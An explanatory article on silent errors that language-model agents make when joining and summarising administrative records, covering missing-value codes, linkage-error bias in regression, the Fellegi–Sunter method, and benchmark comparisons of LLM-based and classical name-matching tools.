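# How reliably language models analyse messy administrative data: name matching, missing values and silent errors

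## Administrative data and errors that do not stop the code

Administrative data are the records an organisation keeps to run a service, such as payrolls, licences, benefit claims and inspections. Researchers, auditors and journalists regularly use them to answer research questions, although the organisation does not collect them for that purpose. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Quality Assurance of Administrative Data (QAAD)* (2015), the UK standard for official statistics built on such records, classes their statistical use as secondary.

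People now give administrative data files to agents, which are language models that open files, write and run code, read the results and continue until they deliver an answer. The person who asked gets a table or a paragraph containing a number, often without looking at the code. If the code crashes, the agent receives an error message and can try again. A silent error is a wrong result that looks normal and comes with no crash, warning or caveat, which makes it harder to deal with.

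### Why the records are untidy

David Hand (2018), in *Statistical challenges of administrative and transaction data*, calls administrative data "data exhaust", meaning what is left once an organisation has used the data to run itself. The records already exist, ideally cover every case instead of a sample, and show what people did rather than what they say in a survey that they did. But the staff who filled them in were doing another job at the time, and the quality of the records suffers as a result.

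One person usually appears in several systems that different offices built for different purposes. Someone in the UK may have a National Insurance number, a Unique Taxpayer Reference and an NHS number. In *Managing digital identity* (September 2026), the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits UK government spending, describes linking the records behind those numbers as a continuing difficulty. In 2019 the NAO counted more than 20 ways of identifying people and businesses across 10 departments and agencies, with no standard format for names, addresses or dates of birth (*Challenges in using data across government*).

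American records have similar problems. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, tested nine federal sources that agencies can use to check whether a recipient may receive public money (*Federal Data*, 2026). All nine had quality problems such as missing, invalid or duplicate data. GAO chose the nine by judgement, so the finding cannot be generalised to other sources. Its explanation probably applies more widely, though. Agencies created many of these sources to meet a legal duty or to manage one programme, not for other agencies' checks.

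Forms and definitions also change. New rules for unemployment benefit can make claims jump in a year when unemployment stays the same. Staff may also leave fields blank. Hand describes a project to predict defaults on bank loans, in which one useful field recorded whether the applicant owned or rented a home. The staff entering it didn't need it for their daily work, and at first they filled it in for only a small percentage of customers.

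Manual data entry also introduces errors. Hand's examples include a weight of 1lb typed as 11lb, values in the wrong column, and "MS", which can stand for Microsoft or Morgan Stanley. Customers introduce errors too. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Hand writing administrative data* (2018) discusses shoppers who put avocados through the self-checkout as carrots, and describes a supermarket that appeared to have sold more carrots than it had in stock.

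Much of this causes trouble only when someone combines the files and counts. In daily use, a payments clerk who sees "GARCIA MARIA" knows whom to pay.

### From request to answer

An agent works in a loop. In Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation, the model returns a command, an application runs it and sends back the output, and the model then either returns another command or answers in text.

When asked to analyse data, a model typically starts by listing the files in the folder, then prints the column names and first few rows of each file. It then writes a script that loads the files, combines them and calculates a figure, and the computer runs the script. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documentation, the tool returns the printed output, any error messages, and a return code, which is 0 for success and anything else for failure. Success means that the program ran to the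 end, and nothing in the result shows whether the figure is right.

If the script crashes, the model reads the error message, changes the code and runs it again. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation describes how a model can keep rewriting and running failed code "until it succeeds". Once the script runs without crashing, the model reads the output and writes its report.

An agent gets automatic feedback when its code crashes, but not when the code runs and produces a wrong total. It can catch a wrong total by writing code to count rows before and after each step or print the largest values in a column, but nothing in the loop requires it to. A preview is a weak substitute, because five rows will probably miss an odd value in a file of 200,000.

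*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data-science agents, formally models an agent's work as a sequence of actions. Each action leaves the data in a new state and returns an observation that shows only part of that state. The survey defines a "silent failure" as a run that ends without an explicit error but yields incorrect or incomplete output. It also counts time-outs that return nothing useful, which the term "silent error" excludes. Even a crash can mislead, according to the survey, because the error message often describes a late symptom and gives little evidence about which earlier step went wrong.

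Fixing a crash can also introduce a silent error. The Python library pandas, which is used for working with tables and comes installed in Anthropic's sandbox, stops by default when a line in a file has too many fields. Its documentation describes a setting that skips such lines without an error or warning. An agent that switches to that setting prevents the crash but leaves the skipped records out of its analysis.

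### A register and a payments file

Take an invented benefits office with two regions. It keeps a register of the people it serves:

| ID | Name | Region |
|---|---|---|
| 00417 | Maria Garcia | North |
| 00552 | José Núñez | North |
| 00618 | Wei Chen | South |
| 00733 | Anna Smith | South |

A different team keeps the payments:

| ID | Name | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 417 | GARCIA MARIA | 1200 |
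| 552 | JOSE NUNEZ | 900 |
| 00618 | Wei Chen | 1100 |
| 00618 | Wei Chen | 1100 |
| 00733 | Anna Smith | 9999 |

Someone typed Wei Chen's payment twice by mistake. The 9999 is a missing-value code, which looks like an ordinary value but stands for "not recorded", "refused" or "not applicable". Here it means "not recorded". The manager asks an agent for total payments by region.

The ID and the name are both identifiers, fields meant to pick out one person or organisation. The agent needs a join to match payments to regions. A join combines two tables by pairing rows that have the same value in a chosen field. Suppose the agent chooses the ID.

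The script first loads both files and reads the IDs as text. This is good practice because pandas by default converts a column of digits to numbers and drops the leading zeros, which in some registers distinguish one record from another. Both columns load as valid text, so the script raises no error.

Next the script joins the tables. The text "417" does not match "00417", and "552" does not match "00552". According to the pandas documentation, a join is "inner" by default and keeps only the keys that occur in both tables, so Garcia and Núñez disappear, and North with them. Pandas gives no error or warning, because an inner join is meant to leave out unmatched rows. Wei Chen's single register row matches both of his payment rows, which is also legitimate, since a person can receive two payments.

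When pandas loads a file, it converts markers such as "NA", "NULL" and "n/a" to missing values by default, but it loads 9999 as an ordinary number. An amount of 9999 could be a real payment or a code for a missing value, and an analyst can tell which only from the office's own documentation.

The script then adds up the amounts by region (1,100 + 1,100 + 9,999 = 12,199). It prints one line, "South 12,199", and exits with return code 0, and the agent reports that figure to the manager. The arithmetic is correct, but the Office for Statistics Regulation warns that quality assurance of administrative data takes more than checking that the figures add up.

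The manager will probably notice if one of two regions is missing, but might not notice if one of 300 local offices is. Repeating the join on names does not help, because "Maria Garcia" and "GARCIA MARIA" differ as text, as do "José Núñez" and "JOSE NUNEZ". The second join also gives 12,199, so it seems to confirm the first.

A slightly different mistake would have stopped the code. If the script reads one ID column as text and the other as numbers, pandas raises an error instead of joining them. A user of the Plotly community forum posted this crash under the title *ValueError*. Two repairs end the crash, and both return a 0. Converting the register's IDs to numbers makes all four people match. Converting the payment IDs back to text gives "618" where the register has "00618", so nobody matches and the result is an empty table.

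The answer depends on small choices of this kind, and every script below runs without an error:

| What the script does | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Reads IDs as text, inner join | no row | 12,199 |
| Reads IDs as text, keeps every register row | 0 | 12,199 |
| Reads IDs as numbers, inner join | 2,100 | 12,199 |
| Same, and turns 9999 into a blank | 2,100 | 2,200 |
| Same, and removes the repeated row | 2,100 | 1,100 |
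| Right answer | 2,100 | 1,100, with one payment unknown |

The last script calculates both figures correctly, but the agent still makes a silent error if it reports them without explanation, because the manager will assume 1,100 is everything South paid.

The bottom row is the reference answer, the result that people have prepared or verified and that a tester uses to score an agent's output. Preparing one takes knowledge that the two files do not contain, such as the fact that Chen received one payment and the meaning of 9999. Test designers can avoid needing this knowledge by planting the defects themselves. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tables with planted defects, pairs each defective table T_p with a corrected table T_r. For a question Q and a calculation f, the reference answer is f(Q, T_r), and a model passes if its answer from T_p is the same.

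### Scoring the matches

Record linkage means deciding which records in two files refer to the same person or organisation when no reliable shared identifier exists, such as recognising that "417 GARCIA MARIA" is the Maria Garcia in the register. Hand divides the computational methods into deterministic and probabilistic. Deterministic methods require records to agree on a set of fields, sometimes starting with strict criteria and relaxing them step by step. Probabilistic methods measure how different two records are on each field, allowing for things like reversed name order, and combine those measures into one judgement about the pair.

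A missed match leaves two records of the same person or organisation unlinked, as happened to Garcia and Núñez. A false match links records of different people or organisations. Suppose the register also lists a Mario Garcia in South, who has received nothing. A rule that ignores capitals, accents and word order, and tolerates one different letter, will link Maria's payment to both Maria and Mario, so the totals for North and South will each include her 1,200.

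Precision is the share of proposed matches that are right, recall is the share of true matches that the method finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The payments file has five rows, so there are five true matches. The exact join on ID proposes three matches, all of them right, so its precision is 1, its recall is 3/5 and its F1 is 0.75. The looser rule, with Mario in the register, proposes six matches, of which five are right, so its precision is 5/6, its recall is 1 and its F1 is about 0.91. None of these scores measures the error in the payment totals, which depends on whose records were missed or wrongly matched and on the amounts in them.

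### Wrong rows, wrong values, wrong meaning

Silent errors fall into three kinds, and they differ mainly in what it would take to notice them.

When the rows are wrong, the calculation runs on the wrong records, as when North is missing, Chen is counted twice, or Maria's payment is credited to Mario. GAO faced the problem of missing records on a larger scale. Most records in the federal list of parties barred from receiving awards lack the identifier that the public spending database uses, because the list does not always require it, so GAO could link only part of the list. An analyst who ran the same join without counting the unmatched records could easily report that few barred parties had received money.

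Blank identifiers can instead make two strangers look like one person. When both tables contain rows with a blank key, pandas matches those rows to each other, unlike most database software. Pandas has options that help catch wrong rows. One labels each row by the table it came from, and another stops the script when keys repeat, but both are off by default. The check for repeats would have caught Chen's second payment, but it would also have stopped the script for anyone who really was paid twice.

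Wrong values are misleading numbers in an otherwise correct set of records. The 9999 is one example, and replacing it with a blank does not fully solve the problem. pandas' *Working with missing data* explains that the library treats missing values as zero when summing, so a column with only missing values sums to 0. This is why North showed 0 in the second script above. A region where nobody recorded any payments looks the same as a region that paid nothing.

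Filling in the missing payment is no safer. If the agent gives Anna Smith the average of the three known payments, about 1,067, the total for South becomes 2,167, which includes an amount nobody recorded. Hand calls filling gaps with the average "all too common" and notes that it makes the data look less variable than they are. Automatic loading can also turn a real value into a missing one, as when an office abbreviates its name to "NA" and the entry is read as blank.

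In a wrong-meaning error, the rows and values are all correct, but the figure doesn't answer the question that was asked. Suppose the register records the region where each person first signed up, but the manager wanted to know which region's budget the money came from. North's 2,100 is then a correct total for people who first signed up in North, not for money from North's budget. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics article gives the example of "employed", which a tax office may define differently from a social scientist who uses its data.

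No row count or range check will find an error like that, because nothing in the table looks wrong. Finding it requires the office's documentation or someone who works there. Even official statistics have this problem. Crime in England and Wales has sometimes risen in police records while falling in the national crime survey, or the reverse, which Hand attributes to different definitions of crimes and victims. An agent given only the police file could compute the trend perfectly and have no way to tell that the survey showed the opposite trend.

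## How wrong matches and miscoded blanks distort a result

Statisticians studied how linkage errors distort results decades before anyone used a language model to link records, and their findings apply whether a person or a model writes the join. The theory gives the exact size of the distortion for some errors, but for others the size depends on facts that are not in the files.

### A stranger's outcome

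Suppose one file records years of schooling, another records annual earnings, and each extra year of schooling goes with 2,000 more in earnings. Then Y = α + βX + ε, where X is schooling, Y is earnings, β is 2,000, and ε covers everything else that affects earnings and averages zero at every level of schooling. An analyst estimates the slope β by fitting a regression line through the linked records.

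Now let a share λ of the linked records carry the earnings of some other person, picked at random. A correct record with schooling X has expected earnings of α + βX. A wrong record has expected earnings of μ, the average for everyone, because a random stranger's earnings have nothing to do with X. Averaging over both gives:

E[observed Y | X] = (1 − λ)(α + βX) + λμ

X appears only in the first term, with the coefficient (1 − λ)β, where λ is the share of matches that are false, or one minus the precision of the linkage. If β is 2,000 and 10% of the matches are false, the expected slope is 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800. A bigger file with the same share of false matches makes the estimate more precise, but its expected value is still 1,800.

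Zhang and Tuoto (2020), in *Linkage data linear regression*, trace awareness of the problem to a 1965 paper by Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan. Scheuren and Winkler (1993), in *Regression Analysis of Data Files that Are Computer Matched*, set out a model of it. Every record in one file is matched to a record in the other, with the same probability p of a correct match and the same probability q of a match to any particular wrong record. The estimated slope is then multiplied by p − q. In a large file this factor is almost 1 − λ, where λ is the total probability of a wrong match, because q is λ divided among all the wrong candidates.

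Neter and colleagues also proved that under these assumptions the linked outcomes have the same mean and variance as the true ones, which makes the error hard to see. The average and spread of earnings look right after the join, even though the correlation between earnings and schooling has dropped by a tenth. An analyst would probably conclude that schooling matters a little less than expected.

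### When the wrong person is a similar person

Scheuren and Winkler doubted that the equal-chance assumption would ever hold in practice. A typing error in "Maria Garcia" is far more likely to lead to Mario Garcia than to Wei Chen. Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, which describes a software package for record linkage, give a more general formula:

fitted slope = (1 − λ) × slope among true matches + λ × slope among false matches

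If the false matches are random strangers, the slope among them is zero and the fitted slope is again 1,800. But people with similar names may be siblings or come from the same community, in which case their schooling and earnings are also similar. If the slope among the false matches is 1,000, the fitted slope is 1,900. Matching someone to a similar person therefore distorts the slope less, although the mistake may matter a great deal to the two people.

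False matches can also create a relationship that does not exist, as *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* warns. Suppose 5% of people in each of two groups have died, and an agent identifies the deaths by matching names to a death register. One group has more common surnames, so the agent wrongly matches 4% of its survivors to someone else's death record, compared with 1% in the other group. The calculated death rates would be 8.8% and 5.95%.

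The bias also depends on which column came from the second file. In *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error*, Slawski (2025) derives this bias for the average effect of a treatment, such as a training course, when the analyst has to adjust for people's backgrounds. If only the outcomes come from the second file, random mismatches multiply the estimated effect by 1 − λ, as before. If the record of who took the course comes from the second file, the bias depends on who tended to take it and on how background affects the outcome, and it reduces to the simple formula when everyone had an even chance of taking part. If the background data come from the second file, there is no bias as long as everyone was equally likely to take part. An agent that divides every estimate by 1 − λ will therefore make some estimates less accurate.

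Results from real files with known true links broadly fit the theory. *Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses using data* examined records from rural Tanzania, where up to 40% of the matches were false at the loosest matching setting. False matches weakened the association under study, and missed matches made the estimate less precise.

### One name, several people

If the register lists three people called Anna Smith and the payments file has two payments under that name, a join on the name pairs every person with every payment and returns six rows. At most two of those rows match a payment to the right person. Each payment now appears three times, so payments of 500 and 700 add up to 3,600 instead of 1,200. The extra rows also inflate the sample size, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

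The number of rows a name produces is its count in one file multiplied by its count in the other, so a few common names can make up most of the matched file. A name that 100 people hold in each file produces 10,000 rows.

Robach and colleagues ran a join of this kind on the Emilia-Romagna records from two waves of the Bank of Italy's household survey. The files held 1,479 and 1,524 people, with 898 in both. They paired records that agreed on year and region of birth, sex, marital status and occupation. This produced 710 true matches and 3,494 false ones, so 83% of the pairs were false. If those false matches were random, a regression on the joined data would estimate a true slope of 2,000 as about 340. For the whole country, with about 20,000 people in each file, 86% of the pairs were false.

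Counting rows will catch a join that turns two files of about 1,500 rows into one of 4,204, but it helps less when losses and gains offset each other. For example, a join that drops 300 unmatched people and adds 300 spurious rows returns the same number of rows it started with.

### A gap that is not there

Suppose that two groups each have 1,000 people, and 500 in each group receive a benefit, so the true rate is 50% in both. An agent matches both groups against the benefit records. It finds 95% of the recipients in the first group and 80% in the second, and counts everyone it did not find as a non-recipient. It therefore counts 475 and 400 recipients, and reports rates of 47.5% and 40%.

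Dropping the unlinked people works if the second file records a yes or a no for everyone and if, within each group, recipients link as easily as non-recipients. The rates in the two groups are then 475 of 950 and 400 of 800, both 50%. But a benefits file usually lists only recipients, so an unlinked person may be a non-recipient or a recipient the join missed. Dropping everyone unlinked would in that case leave a file in which 100% of people receive the benefit.

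In *Reflections on modern methods*, Doidge and Harron (2019) describe links as "meaningfully interpreted" when the existence of the link is itself the data. Their standard example is a death register, where a missed match makes a dead person appear to be alive. False matches have the opposite effect, so the two errors can cancel out in the total number of deaths even though many individual records are wrong.

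The gap in the example disappears if the analyst divides each rate by its own group's link rate (47.5% / 0.95 = 50% and 40% / 0.80 = 50%). Dividing both rates by the overall link rate of 87.5% instead gives 54.3% and 45.7%, a wider gap than before. So if an agent reports only that 87.5% of records matched, the figure is accurate but can't be used to correct the error.

Link rates often differ between groups. Surnames change when people marry and addresses change when they move, and *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* notes lower match rates among more vulnerable or deprived people. *Data linkage in medical research* says it is difficult to keep linkage quality even across ethnic groups.

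Tightening the matching rule reduces false matches but makes this problem worse. In *Causal Record Linkage*, Robach, Hof and colleagues (2026) point out that a strict rule favours people with distinctive details, because only they can produce a confident match. For the Emilia-Romagna data, the *FlexRL* researchers chose a cut-off they considered a reasonable compromise, which kept 282 pairs. It found only 26% of the true matches, and 16% of the pairs it kept were still false.

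### A code that counts as money

A missing-value code does its damage through the size of the number. Suppose the true mean income in a file is 30,000, and 2% of records contain 999,996, the office's code for "refused". The calculated mean is:

0.98 × 30,000 + 0.02 × 999,996 ≈ 49,400

If the code is −1 instead, the mean is about 29,400. This error is much smaller and therefore much harder to notice. An average income of 49,400 might strike someone as too high for a benefits office, but 29,400 looks plausible.

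Missing-value codes also distort comparisons between groups when they are treated as real values. If the real values in two groups both average 30,000, but 3% of records in one group and 1% in the other contain the code 999,996, the calculated means are about 59,100 and 39,700.

Miscoded blanks can distort a regression far more than false matches do. Suppose income is now the predictor, with a standard deviation of 15,000, and the 2% of coded records are otherwise typical. The coded values are so far from the rest that they account for nearly all the variance in the column, and the fitted slope falls to about 1% of its true value. With 2% random false matches, it would fall only to 98%. The median barely moves in either case, so comparing it with the mean is an easy way to catch a large code, though it will not catch −1.

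### Why a value is missing

Once an agent has turned the codes into blanks, it has to decide what to do with them. Many scripts drop incomplete rows. Whether that is safe depends on why the values are missing, and the usual classification of those reasons goes back to Donald Rubin's *Inference and missing data* (1976).

Values are missing completely at random when the chance of a blank doesn't depend on any of the data, recorded or not. They are missing at random when the chance depends only on recorded data. They are missing not at random when the chance still depends on the missing value itself after accounting for all the recorded data.

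If 500 full-time workers have an average income of 40,000 and 500 part-time workers have an average of 20,000, the true mean is 30,000.

- A computer fault wipes the income of every fifth person, whoever they are. The values are missing completely at random. Dropping those rows leaves an expected mean of 30,000, estimated from fewer people.
- The office that handles part-timers skips the income field for half of them, regardless of what they earn. The values are missing at random. Dropping the incomplete rows leaves 500 full-timers and 250 part-timers, and the mean rises to about 33,300. The file records who works part-time, so the analyst can calculate each group's mean separately, weight the two equally and get back to 30,000.
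- The best-paid people of both kinds refuse to answer. The values are missing not at random. The mean comes out too low, and nothing in the file shows by how much.

No test on the file alone can separate the last two cases, because the evidence that would settle it is what's missing.

Regression is less sensitive to dropped rows. Dropping incomplete rows leaves the slopes unbiased if the model is right and, among people with the same predictor values, the chance of a row being incomplete does not depend on the outcome. This can hold even when the blanks are not random. For example, if high earners leave their income blank and income is a predictor of hospital visits, the remaining rows still lie around the same line. If income is the outcome instead, the highest values are missing and the line is usually too flat.

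When the second file covers everyone, missed matches can be treated as missing data, because an unlinked person's values from that file are blank. Doidge and Harron warn that excluding unlinked people can bias the result when the chance of a missed match depends on a variable in the analysis.

Blanks that came from different codes also need different treatment. A person who refused to give a wage has a wage that is missing from the file, while a person coded "not applicable" because they have no job has no wage, and filling one in would make them look employed. An agent that converts every code to the same blank removes this distinction.

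### Correcting for linkage error afterwards

If mismatches are random and the analyst knows λ, division corrects the result, here 1,800 / 0.9 = 2,000. Most research since has tried to use weaker assumptions. *Regression Analysis with Linked Data* (Lahiri and Larsen, 2005) derives an unbiased estimate for when the analyst knows the probability that each pair of records is a true match.

Those probabilities have to be accurate. Scheuren and Winkler tested their correction on simulated outcomes attached to real files of 10,000 records, whose true matches they knew. When matching was good, the correction was unnecessary. When matching was middling, with small errors in a seventh of last names and a fifth of first names, the correction worked well. When matching was poor, it worked with the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice, but failed with the estimated ones because they were too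 inaccurate.

A newer family of methods gets part of the information from the outcomes themselves. It treats the linked file as a mixture of true pairs, which follow the regression, and false pairs, in which the outcome is unrelated to the predictors. After a rough first fit, the program calculates for each pair:

P(false) = λf(y) / [λf(y) + (1 − λ)f(y | x)]

Here f(y) is how common the outcome is in the whole file, and f(y | x) is how common the regression predicts it to be among people with the same predictor values. If λ is 0.1 and a person's earnings are 20 times rarer among people with their schooling than in the whole file, the probability of a false match is about 0.69. The program then refits the regression with less weight on doubtful pairs, updates λ, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. *A General Framework for Regression with Mismatched Data Based on Mixture Modeling*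 (2023) applied this method to a real file with an expected mismatch rate between 3.7% and 8.1%, and estimated the rate at 7.2%.

One risk is that a correctly matched but unusual person looks just like a false match. Slawski accepts that mixture methods are sensitive to a wrong model. He proposes using an audit sample, a random set of pairs that a reviewer has checked, possibly with outside information. The estimate then no longer depends on having the right model for the outcome.

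Bukke and Slawski (2025), in *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis*, extend the method to files where the chance of a mismatch depends on the predictors, for instance when age serves both to link people and to explain their outcomes. They also list what an analyst might be able to use:

- a score for how likely each match is to be correct
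- the blocks, or subgroups, within which the linker looked for matches
- the expected overall mismatch rate
- a marker for pairs that are safe to treat as correct

The method still runs with none of these, but it then has to assume that mismatches are equally likely throughout the file.

How much wrong matches matter depends on how well the predictors explain the outcome. In *Regression Analysis After Bipartite Bayesian Record Linkage*, Hu and Reiter (2025) generate several plausible linked files instead of one, fit a mixture model to each, and combine the results so that the final estimate reflects uncertainty about the links. In their simulations, when the predictors explained 60% or more of the variation in the outcome, the results could be comparable to those from perfect links. When they explained 30% or less, the method needed some matches known to be correct. Analyses of individual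 incomes or health often fall in that lower range.

None of this recovers people the join missed. Bukke and Slawski assume that missed matches are ignorable, much like values missing at random. Robach, Hof and colleagues correct for missed matches by reweighting or modelling the linked people to resemble everyone in the original file, which must be available. Their methods do not remove the shrinkage caused by false matches, and these researchers advise caution, or giving up on the causal estimate, when the share of false matches is not controlled.

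That share is hard to estimate even with both files available. For the 282 Emilia-Romagna pairs, *FlexRL* reports estimates of 2% and 10% from its two methods, but the true share was 16%.

While its script runs, an agent that links and analyses two files in one script has nearly all the information these methods require, including the unmatched rows from both files, the number of candidates for each record, and similarity scores if it used a fuzzy match. If it saves only the merged table, that information is lost. The recipient cannot calculate link rates by group or distinguish a pair that agreed on a unique number from one chosen among six people named Anna Smith. Rebuilding the links requires both the original files and the script.

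Scheuren and Winkler recommended in 1993 that whoever links the files should pass on the doubtful and rejected pairs as well as the accepted ones, with probabilities if available, even after a clerk has reviewed them. An analyst can then at least run the same calculation separately on the certain and doubtful matches and see whether the answer changes.

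## Matching names: experiments with known true pairs

The match probabilities that Scheuren and Winkler wanted analysts to receive usually come from a method that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter developed at Statistics Canada in the late 1960s. *Privacy preserving record linkage in the context of a national statistics institute*, a paper on the UK government's website, describes it as still the gold standard and the basis of most linkage systems in official statistics. Researchers have since compared the method with language models on files where they already knew which records matched.

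### Weighing agreement and disagreement

The Fellegi–Sunter method compares two records field by field and gives each field a weight that depends on two probabilities. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. m is below 1 because staff make typing errors and people change their names. The second, u, is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. If a register covers 80 equally common birth years, two different people share a birth year with probability 1/80, so u for birth year is 0.0125.

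When a field agrees, the pair's score goes up by log2(m/u). When it disagrees, the score changes by log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records match.

Suppose a payment record and a register record have the same surname and birth year but different first names:

| Field | m | u | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | agrees | log2(0.95/0.01) = +6.57 |
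| Birth year | 0.98 | 0.0125 | agrees | log2(0.98/0.0125) = +6.29 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.02 | disagrees | log2(0.10/0.98) = −3.29 |
| Total | | | | +9.57 |

A total of 9.57 means that this pattern is about 760 times as likely for one person's records as for two different people's. The probability of a match also depends on how rare matches are. If the register lists 10,000 people and one of them received the payment, the odds that any given row is the right one are 1 to 9,999 before any fields are compared. Multiplying these prior odds by 760 gives odds of 0.076, which is a probability of about 7%. If the first names had agreed too, the total would have been 18.35 and the probability about 97%.

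Nobody knows m and u in advance, so the software estimates them from the files. It treats the pairs as a mixture of two groups:

P(pattern) = γ × P(pattern | match) + (1 − γ) × P(pattern | non-match)

Here γ is the share of all pairs that match. The program starts with rough values, calculates a match probability for every pair, re-estimates m from the pairs that look like matches and u from the rest, and repeats until the values settle. It doesn't need any pairs with known answers. The free packages fastLink and Splink both use this method. fastLink runs in R. The UK Ministry of Justice built Splink for files with millions of records, according to *On Developing Splink* (2025).

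Robach and colleagues note that adding up the weights is correct only if the fields are independent within each group. Surname and address are not independent, because relatives often share both. Two sisters with the same surname and address get full credit for each agreement, so their score is too high.

The software also needs a rule for when two names agree. fastLink and Splink can use Jaro–Winkler similarity, which compares the letters in two strings and gives a score from 0 to 1. This score can be misleading. In an example from *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026), "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97, although they are probably different people, while "Robert" and "Bob" score 0.50.

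### Four tools and a million voters

In October 2026 Dasanaike compared fastLink and Splink with two newer tools, fuzzylink and his own EnsembleLink. Fuzzylink has a commercial language model (here GPT-5.2) label some pairs as matches or non-matches, then trains a classifier on those labels to score the rest. EnsembleLink uses smaller open models and no chatbot. For each record it finds up to 60 candidates, half by similar meaning and half by shared runs of letters. Four scorers then rate the candidates, and a scorer gets more weight if its first choice usually agrees with the others'.

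The main test used North Carolina's voter files. Dasanaike took 2,000 voters whose address had changed between 2023 and 2025 and looked for each one among a million records from 2025, using only name and birth year. A permanent voter number, which he hid from the tools, showed whether each link was right. In a second version, he removed the true records for 400 of the 2,000 voters, so the correct answer for them was no link.

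| Tool | F1, everyone has a match | F1, one in five has none | Recall, one in five has none | Voters without a match who got a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleLink | 0.975 | 0.961 | 0.944 | 6.5% |
| fuzzylink | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.944 | 1.0% |
| fastLink | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.922 | 1.8% |
| Splink | 0.974 | 0.953 | 0.934 | 8.8% |
| Jaro–Winkler only | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.939 | 4.5% |

When every person has a match, the tools score less than one point apart, and a plain average of string similarities does about as well as anything else. Language models add very little when the names are clean and birth years are available.

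The last column matters more for administrative data. EnsembleLink and fuzzylink found the same share of true matches in the second version, but EnsembleLink linked about 26 of the 400 missing voters to the wrong person and fuzzylink about 4. The F1 scores barely show this difference because most people in the test have a match, whereas in many real linkages most people have none. Suppose only 500 of 10,000 people on a benefits register also appear in a second file, and the rates from the voter test carry over. Each tool would find about 472 of the 500. fuzzylink would add about 95 false links and EnsembleLink about 618, so more than half of EnsembleLink's links would be wrong.

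An analyst can reduce false links by raising the cutoff, the minimum score for linking a pair. But Dasanaike chose the cutoffs in the table using 1,000 other voters whose true matches he knew, and an analyst with two raw files has no such sample. He also tried a fixed cutoff of 0.5, which requires no known matches. With that cutoff, EnsembleLink scored 0.978 when everyone had a match but only 0.892 when one in five had none. fastLink and Splink scored higher in the second case, at 0.951 and 0.935.

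fuzzylink's figures need a caveat too. In the table, GPT-5.2 labelled pairs from the test data itself. When Dasanaike let it label only the other voters, as he thinks is fairer, its F1 in the second version dropped to 0.943, the lowest of the tools. For an office choosing a tool, the higher figure is probably the relevant one, because GPT-5.2 could label the office's own pairs as well and it never sees the true answers. The voter runs cost about $2. However, fuzzylink sends the names to an outside company, which many data agreements forbid, while the other three tools run on the analyst's own computer.

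### When the names look different

The voter files are tidy, so Dasanaike also tested the tools on voter records altered in one way at a time. The tools differed little on records with spelling mistakes, missing values or dropped middle names. On nicknames, fastLink and Splink beat EnsembleLink by about four to six points, presumably because the surname and birth year still agreed.

Both failed when first names and surnames were in each other's fields, or when the whole name was in one field with the surname first, like "GARCIA MARIA" in the payments file above. EnsembleLink handled both cases. A person can easily spot and fix these problems before linking, so the result reflects how the file was prepared as much as the choice of tool. Extra fields such as street and postcode improved every tool's results, and the differences between tools mostly disappeared when they used the full record.

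The gap is much wider when the names are in different scripts. Dasanaike linked names of people, organisations and places in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish to their English forms. EnsembleLink reached an F1 of 0.759 and fuzzylink 0.666, while fastLink and Splink scored about 0.05. Even the better tools made many silent errors. When one name in five had no English counterpart in the file, EnsembleLink still linked 34% of the names without a counterpart, and fuzzylink linked 29%.

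Administrative work often involves matching company names, since licences, contracts and inspections often identify a firm only by what someone typed. Statistics Canada links outside business lists to its business register by name, and *Efficient Record Linkage for Large Datasets by Business Names* (Ather, Godbout and MacNeil, 2025) explains that this becomes harder to compute as the files grow. Dasanaike measured an F1 of 0.949 for fuzzylink, 0.876 for EnsembleLink, 0.811 for Splink and 0.771 for fastLink on pairs of company records with details such as country and founding year. fuzzylink's clear lead probably comes from GPT-5.2 having been trained on text about many of these companies. Its training data will have included less about small local firms, such as plumbers.

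Files with no names at all are the other extreme. Robach and colleagues simulated two files of 250 and 300 records with 200 people in common, using four coded fields, one of which could change over time. fastLink found 51% of the true matches, and 30% of its links were false. Their own FlexRL package found 57%, with 18% of its links false, but they had generated the data to suit its model. A language model would have little to use in such a file, because the codes carry no meaning for it to recognise.

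### Asking a model about each pair

An agent could also skip the linkage software and read the candidate pairs itself. *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?* (Shrestha, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 2,194 pairs of product listings from two shops. Half the pairs were true matches. The model was compared with a simple rule that links two products if the words their names share make up at least 20% of all the words that appear in either name.

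The rule reached an F1 of 0.950 and the model 0.948. The model was better at a second task, spotting products listed with the wrong manufacturer. Its F1 was 0.833, against 0.721 for a rule that looked for the manufacturer's name in the title. The model could recognise that "SYMC Backup Exec" comes from Symantec, even though the title doesn't contain the name "Symantec".

Shrestha also tried to improve the matching prompt by telling the model to prioritise shared product codes. This looked like an improvement in a small trial, where it corrected 28 of 67 earlier mistakes and introduced an error in only 1 of 50 other answers. But on all 2,194 pairs, it lowered F1 to 0.914.

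The scores are high partly because the non-matches were random pairs of products, most of which look nothing alike. Shrestha notes that another team's test on the same catalogues, with about eight non-matches for every match, gave an F1 of 0.849. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, saw a similar drop with a single matcher, a neural network that they trained to link PhD graduates to their later publications. Its precision was 96.6% when half the pairs were true, but 83.2% on the full set of candidates, where only about 13% were true and there were more wrong pairs for it to accept.

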